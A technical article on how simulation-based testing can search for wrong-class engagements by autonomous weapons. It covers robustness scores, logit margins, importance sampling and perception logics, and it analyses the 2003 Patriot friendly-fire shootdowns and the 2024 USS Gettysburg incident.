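# Searching for wrong-class engagements: test objectives for failures without a continuous margin

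## Why a wrong-class engagement gives a search nothing to follow

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and engages targets without a further decision by a human operator. To do this, it sorts the objects its sensors detect into classes, such as missile, hostile aircraft and friendly aircraft. A wrong-class engagement occurs when the weapon engages an object it has misclassified, for example by firing on a friendly aircraft it has labelled a missile. Such errors should be rare in a mature system, and testers cannot look for them by flying crewed aircraft past a live weapon, so they use simulation. Because a simulator can vary far more conditions than a person could try by hand, testers let a search program choose the conditions.

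Search works well for many kinds of failure because each simulated run yields a number that shrinks as the failure gets nearer. A car that misses a pedestrian by half a metre came closer to an accident than one that misses by ten, so the search can continue from the half-metre run. A wrong-class engagement yields no such number. The weapon either engaged the friendly aircraft or did not, and a run that ended correctly looks the same whether the classifier was certain or close to choosing the wrong class. Researchers have published several ways around this problem, mostly for cars, aircraft and image classifiers, but little comparable work on weapons is public.

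### Falsification

Falsification is an automated search for a simulated run that violates a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes its parts. The system under test is the autonomous system, or a simulation of it, whose failures the tester wants to find. It operates in an environment, and a disturbance is anything the search may vary in that environment, such as sensor noise, weather, the geometry of an approach or the behaviour of other actors. The simulator takes a disturbance and produces a run, a record of how the situation developed over time. The requirement divides runs into acceptable ones and failures. Most falsification methods treat the system as a black box, which is often the only option for a large neural network. The tester supplies inputs and observes outputs without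 reasoning about what happens in between.

The last component is the optimiser, the algorithm that picks the next disturbance based on earlier results. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) writes the procedure as a loop. The optimiser proposes a disturbance, the simulator runs it, and a monitor scores the run against the requirement and passes the score back. The loop stops when a score falls below zero, which means a failure, or when the budget of runs is used up. Using up the budget does not prove the system safe, since the search may have missed the disturbances that cause a failure.

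The running example in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the loop. A simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds. A disturbance consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, each spread evenly over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, the car reaches about 119.6 within the 20-second window, so the run passes by 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches about 120.2 and violates the limit by 0.21. The value +0.42 marks the passing run as a near miss, and a search that keeps those settings and adds more throttle will soon find the failure.

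### From a requirement to a number

The two margins in the car example are values of robustness, a number computed from a run and a requirement. Its sign shows whether the requirement held and its size shows by how much. The requirement has to be in a formal language for this, usually signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities behave over time. It builds long statements out of short ones, and each way of building has its own rule for the number:

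| Statement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A threshold: some quantity h is at least 0 | the value of h at that moment |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| always A, within a time window | the smallest value of A in the window |
| eventually A, within a time window | the largest value of A in the window |

A rule for "or" follows from those for "not" and "and": take the larger of the two values.

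Corso and colleagues give a requirement from aircraft collision avoidance that uses most of these rules. At no time may two aircraft be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. In the logic this reads: always not (horizontal gap below 500 and vertical gap below 100). By the rules for "not" and "and", the value at each second is the larger of two margins, the horizontal gap minus 500 and the vertical gap minus 100. Here is an invented run of five observations:

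| Second | Horizontal gap (ft) | Vertical gap (ft) | Horizontal margin | Vertical margin | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 250 | 700 | 150 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 180 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| 3 | 450 | 160 | −50 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 800 | 220 | 300 | 120 | 300 |

"Always" takes the smallest entry in the last column, so the robustness of the run is +60. At second 3 the aircraft were too close horizontally, and the run met the requirement only because they had 60 feet of vertical separation to spare. If a slightly different gust reduces the vertical gap at that second to 130 feet, the robustness drops to +30, and a search that prefers lower values will continue in the same direction. At a vertical gap of 90 feet the robustness is −10, which means the search has found a failure.

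Robustness is an imperfect guide even here. Zhang and colleagues note that when a requirement mixes quantities on different scales, such as engine speed in thousands and road speed in tens, the larger can completely mask the smaller. In the table, the vertical margin does not affect the result until second 3. Still, the robustness value changes when the run changes, so an optimiser can use it to direct the search.

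### The same rules applied to a label

The requirement "never engage a friendly aircraft" contains two yes-or-no facts, whether the object is friendly and whether the weapon engages it. The logic accepts only numbers, so people usually code yes as +1 and no as −1, as Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) do in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* for facts like "the car is in second gear". The requirement becomes "always not (friendly and engaged)".

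Suppose a friendly aircraft crosses the weapon's field of view and the weapon holds its fire. At every second, "friendly" is +1 and "engaged" is −1. The smaller of the two is −1, and "not" turns it into +1. The robustness of the run is the smallest such value over all seconds, which is +1. If the weapon fires, both values are +1 at that second, "not" gives −1, and the robustness of the run is −1. No other robustness value is possible, so every run that ends correctly scores +1, including a run with no friendly aircraft.

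So the robustness is again a pass-or-fail verdict, which is what it was invented to replace. Akazaki and Hasuo explain that such a verdict is "not amenable to hill climb-style optimization" because a requirement that holds comfortably and one that barely holds receive the same value. If an optimiser compares a thousand correct runs, they are all tied, so its next choice is no better than a random draw, whatever algorithm it uses.

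A more detailed requirement can guide a search towards the range where a misclassification would matter, but it doesn't help the search produce one. Suppose the weapon's rules concern only objects within 20 kilometres, and the tester adds that condition to the other two. For a correct run with a friendly aircraft in it, the value at each second is now the larger of +1 and the aircraft's distance in kilometres minus 20. A search would lower this value by flying the aircraft towards the weapon, but at 21 kilometres the value reaches +1 and stays there however much closer the aircraft flies.

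Accounting for timing does not help the search either. Akazaki and Hasuo extend the logic so that the score also depends on when something happens. Their example is an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. The ordinary rules give the same score to an airbag that opens after 1 millisecond and one that opens after 9.99, while the extended rules score the faster one higher. That helps when an event has to occur by a deadline. In a correct run of the weapon, the forbidden engagement never occurs, so there is no moment to measure, and averaging a score that stays at +1 still gives +1. Other extensions of temporal logic deal with class labels directly.

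### What the label leaves out

The missing information often exists inside the classifier. A typical neural-network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. For example, a friendly aircraft might score 5.6 for "friendly aircraft", 3.0 for "hostile aircraft" and 2.1 for "missile", so the label is correct. In another run, with more noise on the radar return, the score for "missile" rises to 5.2 while the others stay the same. The label is still correct and the robustness is still +1, but most engineers would want to know that the aircraft was nearly classified as a missile.

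The two runs differ in their logit margin, which is the classifier's raw score for the wrong class minus its highest score for any other class. The classifier gives the wrong label when the margin is above zero. The margin is 2.1 − 5.6 = −3.5 in the first run and 5.2 − 5.6 = −0.4 in the second. It rises towards a failure, whereas robustness falls. Instead of waiting for the label to change, a search can try to raise the margin, using it as a surrogate, a graded quantity optimised in place of the yes-or-no failure. In statistics, logit has another meaning, the log-odds of an event. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) use it in that sense in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, for a statistical model that they fit to test results.

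A simple example allows methods to be compared by exact calculation. A friendly aircraft approaches, and a single disturbance x sums up everything that makes it look like a missile. In actual use, x follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier labels the aircraft a missile when x exceeds 4, and the logit margin is x − 4. The weapon engages whatever the classifier labels a missile. Real classifiers depend on many disturbances, and their margins are not linear, so the example makes any method that relies on the margin look better than it would in practice.

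### Three tasks, three objectives

How a search should use a graded quantity depends on what the tester wants to know. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing disturbance that is most probable in use. The third task, failure probability estimation, estimates how often the system will fail.

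Only falsification can be done without a probability model. The other two tasks need a nominal distribution, p(x), the assumed probability distribution of disturbances in actual use. Testers build it from data or expert judgement, and any error in it carries over into every result. The failure distribution, which describes the failures to expect in use, is the nominal distribution restricted to the disturbances that cause failure. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives its density as p(x) wherever the system fails and zero elsewhere, divided by the failure probability so that the total is one.

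The three tasks have different answers in the example. For falsification, x = 9 is as good as any other value above 4, and a search that only raises the margin can end up there or further out. Yet the nominal density at 9 is about 10¹⁴ times smaller than at 4, so the run describes an event that will never happen in service. A developer might still learn from it, but it would not help a commander decide whether to switch the weapon on. The most likely failure lies just above 4, because the bell curve falls steeply from there on. The failure probability is the area under the curve beyond 4, about 3.2 in 100,000.

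A search for any failure needs a different objective from a search for the most likely one. To find any failure, the search lowers the robustness or raises the margin and stops at the first failure it finds. To find the most likely failure, it has to continue past that point. Corso and colleagues give a cost function that scores a run by its safety margin until the run fails, and from then on by its probability, so that the search moves from unlikely failures to likelier ones. Adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation, includes the probability in a reward at every time step.

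Estimating the probability of failure requires failures from every region where the system fails, in known proportions, so no single run is enough, however likely that run is. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) criticizes falsification on this ground, because a method that converges on one failure, or one kind of failure, cannot describe the whole distribution. Moss and colleagues conclude that testers should aim for probability estimation. A tester who has sampled the failure distribution has also found individual failures and can pick the most likely one.

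### The price of random testing

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to draw disturbances from the nominal distribution, run the simulator on each, and count the failures. In the example, about one run in 32,000 ends with the wrong label, so a campaign of 10,000 runs has a 73% chance of finding no failures and giving an estimate of zero. PyApprox's *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a software tutorial, notes that such an estimate is correct on average over infinitely many campaigns but useless in any single one.

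A usable estimate of the failure probability requires more than one failure. Biondini (2015), *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, derives the standard error relative to P as the square root of (1 − P)/(NP), where P is the failure probability and N is the number of runs. When P is small, a relative error of 10% requires about 100/P runs. In the example, that is about 3.2 million runs, or six years of computing on a single machine at one minute per run. A weapon that fails one-tenth as often requires ten times as many runs, so for a fixed number of runs, the relative error grows as the weapon becomes more reliable.

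### Sampling where the failures are

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing disturbances from another distribution, under which failures are common, and correcting for the change afterwards. Call this proposal distribution q(x), and let 1[x > 4] stand for 1 when x exceeds 4 and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is an integral, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

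P = ∫ 1[x > 4] p(x) dx = ∫ 1[x > 4] · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, so the tester samples from q, gives each failing run the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) and each correct run zero, and averages over all runs. A failure that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal q than under the nominal distribution p gets a weight of 1/1000. The estimate is unbiased if q can produce every failure that p can. If q leaves out a region of failures, the estimate omits that region's probability, and the results may show no sign of this.

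For the example, let q be a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred on 4. Half of all runs now fail. The weight is the ratio of two bell curves:

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

A failure at x = 4 has a weight of about 0.00034, and one at x = 5 about 0.000006, because the nominal distribution hardly ever produces that value.

How many runs this takes depends on the variance of a single weighted result, which is the mean of its square minus P². The mean square under q is

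∫ 1[x > 4] w(x)² q(x) dx = ∫ 1[x > 4] w(x) p(x) dx = e¹⁶ × P(Z > 8)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The first step uses w(x)q(x) = p(x). For the second, note that exp(−4x)p(x) equals e⁸ times p(x + 4), which moves the threshold from 4 to 8. Now e¹⁶ is about 8.9 million and P(Z > 8) about 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the mean square is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. P² is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, which leaves a variance of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 4.5 times P². Averaging over N runs divides this by N, and a relative error of 10% requires 4.5/N to equal 0.01. N is therefore about 450.

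That is 7,000 times fewer runs than random testing needs, or seven and a half hours instead of six years. The advantage grows as the event gets rarer. *Further Variance Reduction Methods* (Haugh, 2017) makes the same shift for a threshold of 25 standard deviations, where random sampling would need about 10¹³⁷ draws to produce a single hit. Ten million shifted draws are enough to estimate the probability to within one per cent.

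In theory, the best proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every run then fails, every weight equals P, and one run gives the exact answer. But writing down that distribution requires knowing P, the quantity being estimated. Haugh's practical advice is to approximate the distribution by centring the proposal on the most likely failure, which is where the 4 in the calculation came from.

The shift was possible only because the margin was known. A tester who can read the margin runs the simulator at x = 0 and x = 1, gets −4 and −3, and extends the line to zero at x = 4, so two runs are enough to place the proposal. A tester who sees only the label gets "friendly aircraft" both times, and even a thousand more such results would not show whether the failures lie above or below, or how far away. If this tester guesses the wrong direction and centres the proposal on −4, the identity still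 holds, but by the same calculation a 10% error now takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ runs, far more than random testing needs. Biondini warns that a bad proposal can do this, and that choosing a good one requires knowing which conditions are likely to produce the event.

Some methods acquire that knowledge as they go. The cross-entropy method, for example, ranks a first batch of runs by how close each came to failure, moves the proposal towards the worst of them, and repeats. Multilevel splitting approaches the failure through intermediate scores. Both need a score that can rank correct runs. Moss and colleagues had no such score when they tested a neural network that detects runways for an aircraft on approach. Their test returned only whether the network had missed the runway, and they concluded that a system with such an output "cannot effectively use these methods".

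## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: where a wrong label comes from

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft misidentified as missiles. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a radar, software that classifies the objects the radar tracks, and launchers. Its main task in Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, short-range rockets that fall steeply on their targets. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

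The British case is better documented. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Late on 22 March, a Tornado strike aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

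On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station (Riggs, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that one of the two aircraft shot down was labelled an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile. The Tornado was the one labelled an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the supposed ballistic missile. Much less is public about how the F/A-18 got its label. The Board's full report is classified, and the Board warns in its public summary that the data are often too thin to establish exact causes. A Washington Post article of December 2004, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reports that a military investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. Only the Tornado's path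 from radar track to launch is public in enough detail to follow step by step.

### The chain from track to launch

Some steps in that path depend on measurements that can move closer to or further from a limit, while others have only two outcomes.

| Link | What happened to the Tornado | Graded quantities | Yes-or-no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track formed | The radar followed the aircraft into its descent | Speed, height, heading, descent angle | Whether the track follows one real object |
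| Class assigned | The flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile | Distance of each measurement from its threshold | The label |
| Identification check | The battery received no reply | None | Reply or silence |
| Engagement rule | Self-defence rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile | Time left to decide, about one minute | Permission to fire |
| Launch | The crew fired | None | Launch or no launch |

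The wrong label came from the Patriot computer's rules for identifying hostile missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, these rules used a target's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification reply. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them by flying at the published speeds and heights for a return to its base. The inquiry favoured much tighter criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

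The identification friend or foe (IFF) check should have caught the error. In this check, a battery sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

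The check was also less independent of the label than the table suggests. The lack of a transponder reply was one of the criteria for classifying a target as a missile, so the dead transponder both removed the evidence that the aircraft was friendly and helped get it labelled hostile.

After that, few safeguards remained to prevent a launch. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had no wide picture of the airspace, which might have made it obvious that the aircraft was a friendly one returning home. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement, but the inquiry judged those rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft once it had been mislabelled.

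The Defense Science Board thought this largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but fitted Iraq poorly. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If, for illustration, the software had labelled one friendly sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every label would have been wrong about four times in five. A nominal distribution for testing such a weapon has to reproduce the actual ratio of aircraft to missiles.

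### A distance to the threshold

A classifier built on thresholds allows a tester to measure how nearly a correct run went wrong. The Ministry of Defence did not publish Patriot's criteria, so every number in the following example is invented. Suppose the software labels a track an anti-radiation missile when four conditions hold at the same moment:

- the speed is at least 200 metres per second
- the descent angle is at least 6 degrees
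- the heading is within 10 degrees of the line to the battery
- there is no IFF reply

The first three conditions are graded, so each can be given a margin that is positive when the condition holds. For speed and descent angle, the margin is the measured value minus its threshold, and for heading it is 10 degrees minus the heading error. These margins have different units, and Zhang and colleagues' warning about mismatched scales applies, so 20 metres per second, 1 degree of descent and 5 degrees of heading each count as one unit here. All the conditions must hold together, so by the rule for "and" the flight margin is the smallest of the three. Like the logit margin, it rises as the track gets closer to a wrong label and crosses zero when the track meets the criteria.

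Here is a friendly aircraft on its way home:

| Second | Speed (m/s) | Descent (°) | Heading error (°) | Speed margin | Descent margin | Heading margin | Flight margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 0 | 12 | 1.5 | −6.0 | −0.4 | −6.0 |
| 10 | 226 | 3 | 9 | 1.3 | −3.0 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| 20 | 222 | 5 | 6 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 30 | 218 | 5.5 | 4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| 40 | 204 | 4 | 15 | 0.2 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

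The aircraft never meets the criteria. Its flight margin peaks at −0.5 at second 30, limited by the descent angle. If a search steepens the descent at that moment to 6.2 degrees, the flight margin rises to +0.2, and the aircraft gets the wrong label if its transponder is dead.

The same arithmetic shows the effect of the inquiry's tighter criteria. Raising the descent threshold from 6 to 9 degrees lowers the peak for the original run from −0.5 to −3.5. But the software would then no longer recognise a real missile on a shallow approach, which is why the threat from Iraq mattered to the inquiry's argument.

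A wrong label leads to an engagement only if it lasts until the crew fires. The inquiry thought that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed, had the crew waited. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew needs 20 seconds to fire. An engagement then requires the flight margin to stay at or above zero for some 20-second stretch. By the rules for "always" and "eventually", the tester takes the lowest flight margin in each stretch and then the highest of those. With a reading every ten seconds, a stretch covers three rows of the table, and the lowest values are −6, −3 and −2. The run therefore scores −2, well short of an engagement.

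Steepening the descent at second 30 leaves that score at −2, because by second 40 the aircraft has turned away and is levelling out. To raise the score, a search has to hold the aircraft on a fast, steep path towards the battery. The requirement determines which of the two scores to use. If the tester wants to find any wrong label, the flight margin at a single moment is enough, but in many of the runs the search finds, the label will disappear before anyone could act on it.

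All this depends on access to the thresholds, which the people who program the battery have but an outside tester who sees only the display does not. A neural classifier has no descent-angle threshold to read, so a tester has to use its logit margin instead.

### Where the distance runs out

The missing IFF reply is the fourth condition, and it has no margin. If silence is coded as +1 and a reply as −1, the rule for "and" makes the combined score at each moment the smaller of the flight margin and this value. With a working transponder, the scores for the five rows are −6, −3, −1, −1 and −2, so the peak is −1. If the search steepens the descent to 6.2 degrees, the peak is still −1, even though the aircraft now meets the flight conditions for a missile. The flight margin guides the search only until it reaches −1, because raising it further doesn't change the combined score.

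Having two IFF modes makes the plateau wider, because in this model a friendly aircraft stays silent only if both Mode 4 and Mode 1 fail. A search that only disables Mode 4, or only leaves out the Mode 1 codes, gets the same score as before, so it has to do both at once without guidance from the score. The Tornado met both conditions on the same night. A complete power failure in its transponder might have silenced Mode 1 even with the codes loaded, and the inquiry claimed only that the missing codes made the accident more probable.

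The tester can avoid this problem by switching the transponder off in every run and searching over the flight path, where the margin works. The tester then multiplies the resulting probability by the fraction of sorties flown without a working reply to get the overall failure probability. Suppose one sortie in 500 has a dead transponder and one in 200 of those matches the missile profile for long enough. The joint probability is one in 100,000. By the rule of about 100/P runs for a 10% error, random testing that varies both the reply and the flight path takes ten million runs, while random testing with the transponder off takes about 20,000.

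The saving means that the figure of one in 500 has to come from outside the simulation. The Tornado shows how such a figure can be wrong. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it satisfactory, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered a single query during the mission. Maintenance records would have listed this transponder as working. Training exercises would have been a better guide, since the Defense Science Board remarked that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many of them and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

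The margin also fails when tracks are swapped. When two objects pass close together, tracking software can attach the measurements of one to the history of the other. If an aircraft is assigned a missile's track, the classifier receives a missile's speed and descent and correctly classifies them as a missile's. The aircraft's own flight margin may be −6 throughout. A tester can make a swap more likely by flying the two objects closer together, but that relies on a guess about the tracker, because the classification rules don't measure how close it is to a swap.

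Something of this kind may explain the F/A-18's label. A jet in ordinary flight does not rise and fall like a ballistic missile, so it seems unlikely that it drifted gradually over a threshold. The published findings do not settle the matter, but they do show that matching tracks was a general weakness. The Defense Science Board concluded that the means to match tracks from different sensors across the air-defence network were "simply not there". A search guided by flight margins looks for failures that pass through the classifier's thresholds, so it would suit the Tornado's case well but could miss the F/A-18's altogether.

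### When people supply the class

Friendly fire destroyed another F/A-18 two decades later, but the wrong class seems to have come from the ship's crew. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18s as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

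The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The team in the ship's combat information centre, where sailors monitor the sensors and control the weapons, thought they were anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles of that type at the ships that night, sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

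Equipment faults explain why the screens did not show friendly aircraft. The investigation, as quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, describes intermittent IFF failures and a degraded data link, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was down. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the engagements. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but this is hard to reconcile with the faults in its own account. The passages quoted from the investigation deserve more weight.

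Investigators nevertheless held people responsible. They found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. After the first report of an engagement, almost five minutes passed before the officer leading the watch gave the order to hold fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group.

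A tester could reproduce the Tornado's wrong label by simulating only the Patriot's radar and software, because the software displayed a missile and the crew acted on it. The same kind of simulation of the Gettysburg would end with an aircraft marked "unknown", which satisfies the requirement "never label a friendly aircraft a missile". To find the failure, the tester would have to include the crew, and a model of how tired, misinformed people interpret an unknown contact has no threshold that anyone can look up. The time an aircraft spends without a friendly identification could serve as a rough graded substitute, although it doesn't measure what the crew believes.

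### What the Pentagon requires of testing

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and for realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training, doctrine and procedures, these measures must give "sufficient confidence" in how the systems will behave. The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it still applies when a crew makes the final decision.

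Such testing should address mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, but "sufficient confidence" doesn't specify how rare these must be, or whether a long series of correct labels counts as evidence that they are rare. A test campaign could include realistic aircraft on realistic routes but leave every transponder switched on, and so never come near the conditions that killed the Tornado's crew.

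The 2023 text may already be out of date. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on weapons autonomy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg story republished in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva. That period ended in early September. Congress may also write some of the testing rules into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate defence bill that would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

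## Class labels in temporal logic: perception logics and Valued Booleans

Testers have to define a mistaken engagement before they can search for one. Signal temporal logic, the language of the earlier examples, handles a fixed list of measured quantities, such as one car's speed and throttle. A weapon's sensors report a changing number of objects, and each object's label may change over time. Researchers working on self-driving cars had the same problem and developed logics that refer directly to objects and their classes.

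One of these is Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. They cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software never settled on a single class for her and so could not predict her path.

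### Writing the requirement

STPL works on a sequence of frames. In each frame the perception system lists the objects it has found, with an identifier, a class, a probability that the class is correct, and a box around the object's position. Formulas combine expressions such as these:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C(Id) = missile | the object's class is "missile" |
| P(Id) > 0.9 | its class probability is above 0.9 |
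| Dist(Id1, CT, Id2, CT) < 50 | the centres of two objects are less than 50 metres apart |
| ∀Id | for every object in the frame |
| □ | always, that is, in every frame |

In a simulation the tester also knows what each object really is, and an STPL formula can refer to true and perceived objects together. A wrong-class requirement could then read:

□ ∀Id1. ∀Id2. ¬( C(Id1) = true_friendly ∧ C(Id2) = missile ∧ Dist(Id1, CT, Id2, CT) < 50 )

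In words, the weapon must never report a missile within 50 metres of a real friendly aircraft. The class "true_friendly" comes from the simulator's record. The distance condition matches each real aircraft to the track the weapon formed for it. Adding P(Id2) > 0.9 inside the brackets would limit the requirement to high-confidence errors.

Other requirements need no record of the truth. In one of them, an object must receive a class within a second of its detection and keep it until it disappears. Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this on six frames of street video from KITTI, a public driving data set. Here is what the detector reported for object 2:

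| Frame | Label | Probability | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

The label changes in frames 2 and 4, probably for different reasons. In frame 2 the box is as wide as before, so the detector probably gave the same cyclist a new label. In frame 4 the box is half as wide and almost coincides with the box of a separate pedestrian in frame 3, so the identifier has probably jumped to another person. The formula treats both changes as the same violation, although only the relabelling is a classifier error. The jump resembles the track swap that may have caused the F/A-18 shootdown.

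Another of their requirements forbids the class probability from dropping by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the camera's frame rate is low. Object 2 breaks this rule in frame 1, when its probability falls from 0.75 to 0.57. Its label changes one frame later, so here the drop in probability gave early warning of the change.

### The value of a label comparison

A search cannot get that warning from STPL, because every STPL formula is either true or false. The formula P(Id) > 0.9, for example, is false whether the probability is 0.89 or 0.02. Replacing the label test C(Id) = missile with this threshold therefore changes which runs count as failures but gives the search no more guidance. STPL's designers meant it for checking recorded data, where a true-or-false verdict is enough.

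STPL extends an earlier logic, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which could refer to an object's class and detection confidence but not to its position in space. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks formulas in TQTL and a spatial extension of it while a simulated car drives. In the extension, "and", "or" and "always" follow ordinary true-or-false rules, although TQTL's name and the paper's use of "quality" for a formula's value suggest a graded result. The choice of rules hardly matters for a label comparison, because two labels are either the same or different. Any logic can therefore give the comparison at most two values, whether true and false, +1 and −1, or plus and minus infinity.

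The robustness rules of signal temporal logic can give a probability threshold a graded value. Let P_missile be the probability the classifier gives to "missile", and let the requirement be "always not (friendly and P_missile at least 0.5)". For a friendly aircraft, the robustness at each moment is 0.5 − P_missile, the class-probability shortfall. Neural classifiers usually turn logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. In the first section's two runs, missile logits of 2.1 and 5.2 give P_missile values of 0.03 and 0.38, so the robustness is 0.47 and 0.12 instead of +1 for both.

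STPL itself cannot express this because it stores only one class and one probability per object. If the classifier reports its top class, the two runs would be recorded as "friendly aircraft, 0.91" and "friendly aircraft, 0.57". The lower probability indicates doubt but does not identify the competing class. Hekmatnejad and colleagues sketch an extension that stores a probability for every class, but leave it for future work.

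A threshold of 0.5 also doesn't match the point where the label changes. If the missile logit in the second run keeps rising, the label changes when it passes 5.6, the logit for "friendly aircraft", and the missile's probability is then 0.48. With more classes, the winning class can have a far lower probability, so a search may produce a wrong label while the robustness is still positive. Using the missile's probability minus the highest other probability removes the mismatch, as the logit margin does. With either measure, the network can still be confidently wrong.

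### Counting the transitions that remain

Testers can also use graded quantities other than class probabilities. Many systems are hybrid systems, which switch between discrete modes, such as the gears of a transmission, while quantities like speed vary continuously within each mode. Each transition to another mode happens when its condition, called a guard, is met. For example, a gearbox may shift up when engine speed passes a limit.

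Whether the system is in mode M is a yes-or-no question, but a tester who knows the guards can measure how far a run is from M. The tester counts the transitions left on the shortest route to M, then measures the distance to the next transition's guard. A run with fewer transitions left always counts as closer, and the guard distance breaks ties.

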